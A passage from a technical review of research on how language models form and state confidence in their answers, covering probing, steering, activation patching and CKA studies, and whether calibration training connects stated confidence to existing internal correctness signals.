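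Miao and Ungar also computed both directions by subtracting averages. The confidence direction was the average hidden state in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases, and the correctness direction was the same difference between high-accuracy and low-accuracy cases. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between these directions reached +0.26, at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it reached −0.63, at layer 15. They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect". However, the joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and the hidden states come from before the model writes anything. Written reasoning therefore could not have caused the reversal, and the instruction to solve the problem was apparently enough to cause it.

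Miao and Ungar used steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to show that the confidence direction controls the stated number. They asked each question under eleven framings, one of which told the model that it was extremely uncertain of its abilities, and averaged the differences between hidden states that led to high numbers and those that led to low ones. Adding the resulting vector raised Mistral 7B's average confidence on mathematics from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1%. A vector computed on mathematics also shifted confidence on trivia, and they later used such vectors to correct the stated numbers. Because they compared hidden states within one question, the difficulty stayed constant. The vector therefore mainly captures how instructions change the number, and there is little reason to expect it to track accuracy.

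A year earlier, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for hedging in words. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, they averaged the hidden states of questions that a model answered hesitantly and subtracted the average for questions it answered assertively. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding this vector made answers more hesitant and subtracting it made them more assertive. The vectors from three question sets were similar to one another.

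How hesitant the model's answers sounded correlated only moderately with how much its sampled answers varied in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities. The PopQA correlation is low partly because Llama declined 43% of the questions. A model that always replies "I don't know" sounds as hesitant as possible, but its answers don't vary in meaning. Ji and colleagues point out that such cases aren't a real mismatch.

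### What a cosine leaves open

A probe's weights determine how it combines the entries of a hidden state, but its output also depends on how those entries vary across questions. Two probes can therefore have weights that point in very different directions and still give almost the same outputs.

Suppose a hidden state has two features that correlate at 0.9. One probe reads the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and another reads the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between the weight vectors is 0, but the probes' outputs are the two features themselves, so they correlate at 0.9.

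Two probes can also have nearly parallel weights but weakly correlated outputs. Suppose the features x and y are independent, with variances 1 and 10,000, and the probes have weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The cosine between the weights is 0.995. The first probe's output is x and the second's is x + 0.1y, which has a variance of 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 101. Almost all of that variance comes from y, so the outputs have a correlation of only 1/√101, or about 0.10.

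The first case also explains why Miao and Ungar's two methods can disagree. For a target with regression weights w, the difference of averages points roughly along Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If two features correlate at 0.9, the orthogonal weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), which have a cosine of 0.994. If they correlate at −0.9, the cosine is −0.994. Averages mix features that vary together, which regression separates, so a cosine near 0 from one method is compatible with +0.26 or −0.63 from the other. The negative value could arise because the model, under the joint prompt, stated higher confidence on questions it tended to get wrong.

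Noise in the probes also pushes the cosines between them towards zero. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. If two probes recover the same direction, but each with independent noise five times as long as the true vector, their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 25), or 0.04. Both could still predict well if the noise lay along features that hardly vary. The cosine between two probes for the same target, each fitted to half of the questions, would be a useful baseline.

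In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed correctness directions in real networks by averaging the difference between right and wrong candidate answers over fifty questions. In two of three small models, the directions for a science quiz (ARC), MMLU and TruthfulQA had cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. Yet the ARC direction picked right answers in related MMLU subjects 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the models' answer probabilities did. It did not transfer to TruthfulQA. The cosines were similarly small in both cases, so they didn't predict which transfer would work.

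Miao and Ungar recognized part of this problem and ran further checks, which are more convincing than the cosine. They found the direction in the hidden states that best predicted accuracy, removed it, found the next best, and so on until they had removed ten. In the first worked case, this procedure would remove both features, because the second still predicts accuracy after the first is gone. With all ten directions removed, a probe could no longer predict accuracy, but the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R². The ten accuracy directions alone explained at most about 6% of the variance in stated confidence.

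So this base model's stated confidence, given before it attempts a problem, carries little of the accuracy information that a probe can read. This partly follows from the stated confidence being nearly unrelated to accuracy, since accurate predictions of two nearly unrelated quantities will also be nearly unrelated. The probe also shows that the missing information was available in the hidden states.

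A probe that predicts correctness well may be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer, which usually agrees with the truth, rather than correctness itself. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates the two by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether they are right and whether the model judges them right, and comparing the groups' average hidden states. The informative groups are the right answers that the model rejects and the wrong answers that it endorses.

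### Where Gemma forms its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model produces the confidence it states in an answer it has already given. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a newline, followed by instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its choice. The stated confidence was reasonably good for a model without confidence training, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

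The model could compute its confidence at the final colon, just before it gives the rating, or compute it earlier and retrieve it there. Each position receives information only from the tokens up to that point, so at the newline after the answer, nothing yet indicates that the prompt will ask for a rating. If that position already encodes a confidence estimate, the network must have computed it without being asked for it.

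In the steering test, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 25 high-confidence answers and subtracted the average of 25 low-confidence ones. All fifty answers were right, so the difference between the averages could not simply reflect correctness. They scaled this difference vector to 6% or 15% of the hidden state's length and added it at one position and layer. Adding it at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. The vector had no effect at the token right after the newline or at the position from which the model began its answer.

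Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. The researchers first blanked out the answer by replacing its tokens' vectors with averages from other questions, which pushed the stated confidence down to the lowest class. They then restored a single hidden state from the intact run. Restoring the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the next token. Restoring the final colon's state in a late layer recovered nearly all of it, as expected, since the network computes its output from that state. The 24.3% recovery means that the newline's state at layer 25 carries part of the confidence and that much of the rest reaches the output by other routes.

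These results could also arise if the newline stored only the content of the answer. The swap test checks this by moving the newline's state from one question to another. Giving a high-confidence question the state from a low-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the opposite swap raised it. The effect peaked at layer 26. Control swaps between questions with the same level of confidence, which also bring in content from another question, had a smaller effect. Cosine similarity would be nearly useless for finding the difference that affected confidence, because the newline's states share a large common component. At layer 25, the states for almost any two questions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998.

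The last test stopped one token position from attending to another. It used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than a control block did. Stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed it in about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer changed it in about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The order of these layers fits a confidence that forms at the newline and later moves to the colon.

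With the original long prompt, blocking the direct path from the newline to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could pass through the many tokens in between. Blocking all later positions from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50% of the ratings. When only the newline could still attend to that token, 20% changed, so the newline relays much of the information used for the rating.

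Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored confidence only summarizes token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline's hidden state explained a further 38%. They interpret this extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Despite it, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

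Probes could also read both correctness and confidence at the token after the newline. Steering, patching and swapping had no effect there, so the rating apparently doesn't depend on the information at that position.

The main results held in Qwen2.5 7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. The exception was that replacing the newline's state with an average had no effect in Magistral, apparently because the reasoning text contained the same information in many places.

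### How far the two accounts conflict

Miao and Ungar interpret their results as a failure to read out available information, while Kumaran and colleagues interpret theirs as sophisticated self-evaluation. Much of the contrast comes from what each group measured. Miao and Ungar's model rated its chance of solving a problem it hadn't attempted, which is close to what Kadavath and colleagues called P(IK). Gemma rated a particular answer it could see, which is closer to P(True).

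These two kinds of judgement seem to be distinct inside the network. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes for P(IK) and for the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer had a cosine similarity of 0.007. That alone would prove little, but a functional test also supports this. A classifier using P(IK), the stated confidence, the verdict and the answer's token probability predicted whether the language model would later change its answer with an AUROC of 0.919. Adding a probe on the newline's hidden state raised this to 0.958.

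The steering and swapping experiments show that the stated confidence depends on an internal state and isn't just a phrase copied from the training text. They don't show how closely that state tracks correctness. Miao and Ungar's probes address that question, but they can't show which information the model uses. A model could accurately report an internal state that is only a mediocre guide to whether its answers are right.

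In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, confidence phrases predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, and their AUROC for the later decision was 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Calibrated answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness.

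This gap could arise simply because the model withholds every answer whose stated confidence falls below some threshold. Its confidence would then predict its decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything the answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. In Gemma, before any mention of withholding, the internal state after the answer already reflected the later decision along a direction roughly orthogonal to the one for correctness.

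This suggests that at least some of the extra information found earlier in stated confidence, beyond token probability, concerns how likely the model is to keep its answer. It may add little about whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* reports similar evidence. Within each model, largely the same components inflated confidence across datasets. When the researchers substituted other answers, these components responded to the committed answer almost regardless of whether it was correct.

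Results differ on how much information about correctness reaches the confidence a model states. Very little did in the Qwen base model, which had not attempted the problem. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had its answer in context, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65. Instruction tuning, the presence of the answer and the different questions could each explain the difference, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

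### Acting on confidence

If models use an internal confidence signal, it should affect what they do as well as what they write. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with a four-option version of SimpleQA. They recorded each model's confidence in its answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

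The calibrated probability of the original answer predicted these refusals far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o declined about half the time when that probability was 77%. Verbal confidence also helped predict refusals in all four models tested, even after accounting for answer probability, although it was worse at predicting correctness.

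In Gemma 3 27B, steering towards low confidence produced refusals on 66.5% of questions and steering towards high confidence on 7.0%. This is weaker causal evidence than it appears, because the steering vector was not independent of refusing. Kumaran and colleagues built it by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than the refusal option with questions where the two were close. The vector therefore includes the tendency to pick the refusal option and would be expected to change the refusal rate. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids most of this problem. Its vector came from verbal confidence, before the prompt had mentioned withholding an answer, and it still shifted the later decision about whether to answer.

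The models seem to act on their confidence rather than on more accurate knowledge of whether they are correct. In Gemma, a probe applied just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once the two confidence measures were accounted for, the rest of the probe's correctness signal predicted refusals no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

A statement about confidence in a model's text can also affect what the model does next, even when the statement has no basis. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped reasoning models just before they finished thinking and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued and chose between answering and calling a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the median rate of calling the tool was 20.6 percentage points higher after the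 doubtful sentence than after the confident one. For two larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

Most of the changes were on the wrong questions. A median of only 42% moved a model towards asking for help on a question it failed alone, or away from asking on one it could solve, which was 2 points better than chance. The experiment shows that models act on a written statement of confidence largely regardless of whether they can solve the question. It doesn't test whether a model can detect its own uncertainty, because Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the sentences themselves. Without any inserted sentence, the models asked for help slightly more often on questions they failed than on ones they could solve, by a median of 5.6 points.

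A network can also encode an error that affects neither its stated confidence nor, as far as anyone can tell, its answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. They also detected kinds of error absent from the probes' training data. The models without extended reasoning never hedged in their answers. When asked for their confidence, models almost always gave one of the two extremes of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

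The same probes could not predict whether the inserted error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. When the models redid the corrupted step, the probes flagged errors far less often, but accuracy did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded, not that the models use it.

The gap is narrower evidence about uncertainty than the title suggests, because the probes learned to detect a wrong number in the prompt, not uncertainty about the model's own answer. Predicting failure was also a hard test, because the probes were not trained for it and the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of even the clean problems. An error can spoil only an answer that would otherwise have been right, so most of the corrupted problems could not count as failures.

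## What the training changes inside the network

Before fine-tuning, a network can hold information about its errors that barely affects the confidence it writes. Researchers have three main hypotheses about how training improves the written number. The connection hypothesis is that training makes this existing signal determine the confidence tokens but leaves the signal unchanged. The reshaping hypothesis is that training also changes the signal, making it more accurate or easier to read. The new-predictor hypothesis is that the network learns a new calculation, which estimates the chance of being right from the text of the question and answer, as a separate classifier would, and makes little use of the old signal.

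| Measurement | Connection | Reshaping | New predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe on the untrained network | At least as good as the trained confidence | Worse than the trained confidence | Need not be related to the trained confidence |
| Probe at the end of the answer, refitted after training | No better than before | Better than before | No better, unless the new calculation starts there |
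| Probe where the model writes its confidence, refitted after training | Better than before | Better than before | Better than before |
| Removing the old correctness direction from the trained network | Stated confidence loses most of its discrimination | It loses some | It loses little |
| Questions unlike the training data | Works about as well as the old probe does | May work better than the old probe | Works poorly |

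A linear probe can miss part of a signal, so a trained confidence slightly better than the probe would not refute the connection hypothesis. Different hypotheses may also hold for different questions. A more serious problem is that all three predict better information at the position where the model writes its confidence, because the model can't write better numbers without it. Researchers have taken most of their measurements there.

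### A Llama model before and after training

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that a pretrained model already has a weak confidence-related structure and that training sharpens it. "Sharpening" could mean either connection or reshaping. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason, answer and then state a confidence between 0 and 1, using the same reward as RLCR. They describe the model as the instruction-tuned version, so the structure may come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

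| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that are right | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Share of sampled answers that are right when stated confidence is at least 70% | 23.6% | 78.1% |

The starting ECE can't be right for these answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52. The improvement in calibration was therefore probably larger than the table shows. Discrimination improved too. A model that stated 36% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.23, well above the trained model's 0.166.

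To locate the change, Guo and colleagues compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at every position in a reply, using the KL divergence, which Kapoor's drift penalty also uses. The confidence digits changed most per token, while the label "Confidence:" and the individual reasoning tokens changed little. Yet the reasoning accounted for most of the total divergence because it is so much longer. If training lowers the probability of the digit "9" from 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the rest to "3", the divergence is 1.76. Lowering a reasoning token's probability from 0.9 to 0.85 in the same way gives 0.011, so about 160 such tokens add up to one digit. Small shifts in the reasoning could therefore account for part of the effect. The large change at the digits doesn't favour any of the hypotheses, since a reward that depends on the digits would change them in any case.

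It is also unclear whether the reasoning became more hesitant. Guo and colleagues say they used a second language model to sort wrong answers by whether the reasoning sounded assertive or unsure, ignoring the stated confidence. They report that the assertive share fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. But these figures exactly match the shares of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50%, so they appear to be based on the confidence scores.

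The logit lens shows at which layer the number takes shape. It applies the network's output matrix W, normally used only on the last layer, to the hidden state h at every layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · LN(h_ℓ))

LN is the normalization that the network applies before its output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. These probabilities are roughly what the network would output if it stopped at that layer. Guo and colleagues grouped the digits into low, middle and high. Before training, the final layer put most of the probability on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability to low digits for many wrong answers and to more moderate digits for right ones.

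Guo and colleagues conclude that training changed a late step that turns an existing signal into a number. However, the logit lens can detect only information already in the form the output matrix uses. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which applied the logit lens to language models that detect fake news, warns that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word and not one of the possible answers. If training had built a new uncertainty calculation in a middle layer, the logit lens might show nothing until later layers converted the result into digits.

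Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. Guo and colleagues used it to plot the last layer's states at the confidence token. Training changed the plot from a diffuse cloud to a smoother band ordered from low to high confidence. Some change of this kind was almost inevitable, because the model's confidence varied little before training, when it gave even 88.6% of its wrong answers a confidence above 70%. Once the model also used low numbers, the states that produced them had to differ in some direction from those that produced high ones.

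The patching results are harder to interpret. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digits had almost no effect, less than replacing states at random positions in the reasoning. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model assembles its confidence across the whole reasoning text and reads it out at the end. They call this evidence suggestive because they changed only one token's state at a time. A simpler explanation may be that a network chooses each token from the hidden state one position earlier, so replacing the state at a digit's own position can't affect the choice of that digit. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, restoring the state just before the model wrote its confidence recovered nearly all of that confidence.

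Guo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They treat a small training step as a reweighting of complete replies:

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(ηr)

Here r is the reply's reward and η is the step size. Suppose two replies to a question are both wrong, one with 90% confidence and the other with 20%. Their rewards are −0.81 and −0.04, so the step multiplies the odds of the more confident reply relative to the other by exp(−0.77η). A reply with zero probability stays at zero, so training can only amplify correct replies that the model could already produce.

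The conclusion follows, but it rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, including texts with well-chosen confidence numbers that it would almost never produce. The argument also treats each question separately, so it can't explain how the network produces a number for a question it wasn't trained on, which is where the three hypotheses differ.

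### Similar weight changes, different hidden states

Guo and colleagues base their main claim on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the arrangement of hidden states in two networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes CKA as a comparison of similarity matrices. Both networks process the same n texts, and the researcher subtracts each network's average hidden state. The matrix K holds the dot product of every pair of states in one network, and L holds the same for the other. Then

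CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if two networks arrange the texts in the same way, apart from rotation and rescaling. CKA between the untrained and the confidence-trained Llama stayed close to 1 at every layer.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a second Llama model to write a marker for "uncertain" whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. At the marker's position, CKA fell steadily through the late layers. The weights changed by similar amounts in both models, mostly in the value and output matrices of self-attention and in the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. Guo and colleagues conclude that training for stated confidence could build on an existing structure, whereas training for the marker had to create a new internal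 state.

The comparison shows that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on the hidden states. It is weaker evidence about how the two kinds of signal differ, because the training also differed in other ways. The marker model had a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues describe no such round for the confidence model. The marker model's other behaviour also changed more. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of replies with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The paper's figures imply that the model marked about 82% of its wrong answers after training, up from 46%, but also 36% of its right ones, up from 3%. Any of these changes could have shifted the late layers.

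Training can also make an important change while CKA stays near 1, because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which hidden states vary most. Suppose the states have a variance of 100 along one direction and a variance of 1 along another, which represents the network's confidence. If training replaced all the values along the confidence direction with unrelated ones, CKA would still be 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999.

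Tests on real networks have found the same weakness. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the principal components of hidden states in BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. In the last layer, CKA showed no detectable difference until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) ran a similar test on an image classifier and found that an average of 99% of the components had to be deleted before the difference was detectable, meaning larger than the difference between networks trained from different random starting weights.

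The CKA result therefore makes it unlikely that confidence training reorganized the main structure of the states at the confidence token. It doesn't rule out a small new predictor whose output lies along a low-variance direction. It also seems to conflict with the principal-component plots, which show the last layer reorganized along the high-variance directions that CKA weights most. The plots may show each model's own replies, whereas CKA has to compare the models on the same text. If so, part of the difference between the plots comes from the different numbers the models wrote.

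Guo and colleagues did not report results from a correctness probe fitted at the end of the answer both before and after confidence training. That comparison would help show whether training connects stated confidence to information the network already has or reshapes that information. They ran their internal analyses on Llama, and another model may solve the task differently. Trained with the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached an ECE of 0.039 by mostly reporting low confidence, and its accuracy was 21.1%.

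### Training a model to state a probe's estimate

A more direct test of the connection hypothesis is to read the existing signal with a probe and train the model to report the probe's output. Cacioli, who ran the Gemma experiment with the failed filter, did this in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026). The study covers eight instruction-tuned models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, linear probes on the hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in every model except a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99% and carried little of this information.

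The method trains LoRA adapters with the probe's output for each answer as the confidence target. These targets are continuous, unlike the nearly binary ones in the Gemma experiment.

The adapters are on the key and output matrices of self-attention and on the three feed-forward matrices. The query and value matrices stay frozen. The matrix that turns the last hidden state into token probabilities is also frozen, so the network can write a different number only by producing a different hidden state. An adapter on the key matrix can change which earlier positions the network attends to, and one on the attention output matrix can change how the gathered information enters the hidden state. This design is consistent with the connection hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since the feed-forward adapters could also learn a new calculation.

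In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. If this percentage is a plain ratio of AUROCs, random confidence would score between 57% and 66%, so the AUROCs are more informative. Averaged over six training runs per model, the AUROCs were 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. On questions outside the training data, the AUROC was 0.757 for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.834 for PopQA.

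Some of these results come from what Cacioli calls the logit readout, which uses the model's probabilities for all the confidence tokens instead of the single number the model writes. On GSM8K, the readout's average AUROC over ten runs was 0.862, higher than the probe's. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.042. The readout also worked in cases where the written number did not. A user who sees only the written number wouldn't benefit from the readout, which matters for the claim that the model has learned to say what it knows.

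The result was weaker at 70 billion parameters. Two-stage training closed 66% of the gap between the untrained confidence and the probe, with an AUROC of 0.797, but only when confidence was read from the logits. The connection hypothesis doesn't obviously predict that a larger model whose hidden states contain the information would be harder to train this way. Larger models may need different training settings, or their signal may be harder to route to the output.

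*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also found that supervised training on probe scores improved calibration when reinforcement learning did not. On trivia questions, 437 steps with an RLCR-style reward left Qwen3-14B's average confidence between 91% and 93%, although its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised training from the same starting point reduced ECE to 0.031 on familiar questions. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned. The results are consistent with the network having information about its uncertainty but almost never stating low confidence, though supervised targets from another source might have worked as well.

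### Patching at the confidence token

Cacioli tested where the effect of training is located by patching the hidden state at the confidence token. The effect was 91% in the forward direction and 89% in reverse. These are presumably the share of the improvement reproduced by moving the trained model's state into the untrained one and the share removed by the opposite swap. Patching a position in the middle of the question left discrimination at chance. The effect grew almost steadily with layer depth (rank correlation 0.976).

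These results show that the state at this position is nearly enough to produce the improved confidence. Cacioli interprets them as support for the view that poor stated confidence is a routing problem, in which the information is present but doesn't reach the output. But the other hypotheses predict the same results, because the signal has to arrive at the confidence token whether the trained network reads an old one or computes a new one. By the last layer, the state at this position fully determines the next token, so moving it must also move the confidence. Patching at earlier layers has less effect because the network has finished less of the calculation. Cacioli acknowledges that the experiment doesn't trace the effect to particular components.

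Cacioli also reports that 83% of answers stayed the same and takes this as a sign that the intervention is selective. If the model writes its answer before its confidence, as it did in the Gemma experiment, patching the confidence token can't change the answer. The figure may instead compare answers before and after fine-tuning. In that case, about one answer in six changed, more than expected if the adapter had only connected an existing signal to the output. The changed answers could still be as accurate as the original ones.

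### Using the same probe as target and evidence

The probe is evidence that the network held information about correctness before fine-tuning, and it supplies the confidence values that the model learns to write. It counts as evidence because researchers check it against an answer key on questions it was not fitted to. They can check the fine-tuned model's stated confidence in the same way. An AUROC of 0.836 means that the stated confidence separates right from wrong answers, regardless of where its training targets came from.

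After training, however, agreement between the stated confidence and the probe is no longer independent evidence that the model uses the direction the probe reads when it states its confidence. The loss rewarded that agreement, so it shows only that training succeeded. Suppose the probe gives about 80% on questions about geography and 30% on medieval history. A model that wrote those numbers whenever it recognized the subject would match the probe closely on new questions, even if it never used that direction.

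A probe fitted to different questions would be somewhat better evidence, but it could still pick up the same differences between subjects. The old probe may also fail on the trained network only because the adapters change the hidden states it was fitted to. Stronger evidence would come from changing the trained network's hidden states along the old probe's direction before it writes its confidence. If the stated number changes accordingly and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the trained report depends on that direction. Shuffling the targets, as Cacioli did with Gemma, can't distinguish the three hypotheses, because they all predict that training on shuffled targets will fail.

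### Answer uncertainty in confidence reports

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) avoids this circularity by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's reported confidence with a different internal quantity. The study measured how uncertain the model was between the options when it simply answered a multiple-choice question, and asked for its confidence in a separate run. In a second task, the Delegate Game, the model chose between answering a question and deferring.

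The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its answer uncertainty better than chance before any fine-tuning on these tasks. The match improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA training. Training on the Delegate Game also improved the confidence reports, although its labels indicated only whether to answer or delegate and contained no confidence numbers. This transfer suggests that the two tasks use shared information, because a predictor tied to particular number tokens would not transfer. However, the training could have created a new predictor of difficulty that both tasks use, so the transfer does not show that the shared information existed beforehand.

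Training made answer uncertainty easier to read from the hidden states behind the confidence report. It also aligned the directions for stated confidence and answer certainty. The connection hypothesis predicts this kind of change, because information from answering now appears where the model reports its confidence. However, this evidence still comes from the reporting position, and the alignment result has the usual weaknesses of cosine similarity. The interventions are more informative because they show that the reports depend on these directions. Changing the hidden states along the relevant directions altered the confidence reports and largely preserved answer accuracy.

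The study concludes that training routes an internal uncertainty signal into the model's reports and decisions. That signal is answer uncertainty, which is also low when the model firmly holds a misconception. Even a perfect connection between signal and report would therefore make the model report high confidence in its misconceptions. The study supports the connection hypothesis for this one kind of signal, but leaves open whether training helps a model notice errors it makes confidently.

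*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, also from ICML 2026, suggests that such a signal can exist before dedicated confidence training. In an instruction-tuned model, directions for answer uncertainty carried over to new question sets, to stated confidence and to delegation. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had weaker and more selective effects, so the model can probably reach the same decision in other ways. A model trained to report confidence could likewise draw on several signals, so removing one direction might understate how much it relies on information it had before that training.

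### How the three hypotheses fare

The best evidence that training connects stated confidence to information already in the network comes from comparing probes run before fine-tuning with the confidence the models state afterward. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a probe on Gemma before fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.837 in a middle layer at the last token of the answer, and 0.805 in the last layer. The successful training run raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.774, below both probe scores. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the later study also ended within or near the range that its probes had reached before training. In these cases, the network didn't need new information about correctness.

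The trained confidence sometimes beat the probe, as on GSM8K, which is harder to explain if training only connects an existing signal to the model's reported confidence. Kapoor and colleagues also found that adapters did better than a probe on the frozen last layer, especially on open-ended questions. The probe may have used the wrong layer, but in Gemma, switching between the middle and last layers changed AUROC by only 0.03. Training may have reshaped the signal or added a calculation, though a nonlinear signal that linear probes miss would also explain the GSM8K result.

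Wang and colleagues, who moved confidence adapters between snapshots of a model, informally report that in early experiments, good transfer to later snapshots depended on using the model's existing output matrix to read the confidence. A separately trained confidence output did not transfer as well. The existing matrix may restrict the adapter to forms of information that remain stable as the model learns, which would fit the connection explanation. It may also leave fewer trained parts that can go out of date.

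*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested whether agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can tell which tasks they will complete and, separately, which attempts at the same task will succeed. Early in a task, the untrained agent's confidence already ranked different tasks with an AUROC of 0.825. Training for calibration raised this to between 0.848 and 0.897, depending on the method, but only one method's gain was statistically significant. The ability to distinguish attempts at the same task did not improve significantly. Training seems to have strengthened a ranking of tasks that the agent could already express, and to have added little information about how a particular attempt was going.

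The order in which models learn is the strongest hint that training creates a new predictor. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) found that trained confidence starts to track output consistency early in training, and does so across datasets. It tracks accuracy only later, and only on questions similar to those in training. The early, general effect looks like a connection to something the network already had, while the later one looks more like a predictor learned from the correct answers used in training. Catching a confident mistake would require the later one.

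## Whether better calibration shows that the report follows the internal signal

Much of the case for the connection hypothesis rests on a short argument:

1. A model's hidden states predict whether its answers are right.
2. Before training, its stated confidence carries little of that information.
3. After training, its stated confidence is much better calibrated.
4. So training made the stated confidence express what the hidden states already contained.

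Miao and Ungar argue for the first two claims when they describe overconfidence as a failure to read out a signal that is already there. Guo and colleagues draw the conclusion when they say training sharpens an existing structure, though they also offer internal measurements. There is ample evidence that calibration improves after training. The two claims about the untrained model need qualification, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they always held.

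### What the untrained model has and what it states

Simple probes are enough to predict correctness. Kale found that linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in all three domains tested, and infers that the information is already largely linear. But with only 600 training examples per domain, the neural networks were likely to overfit whether or not the information is linear.

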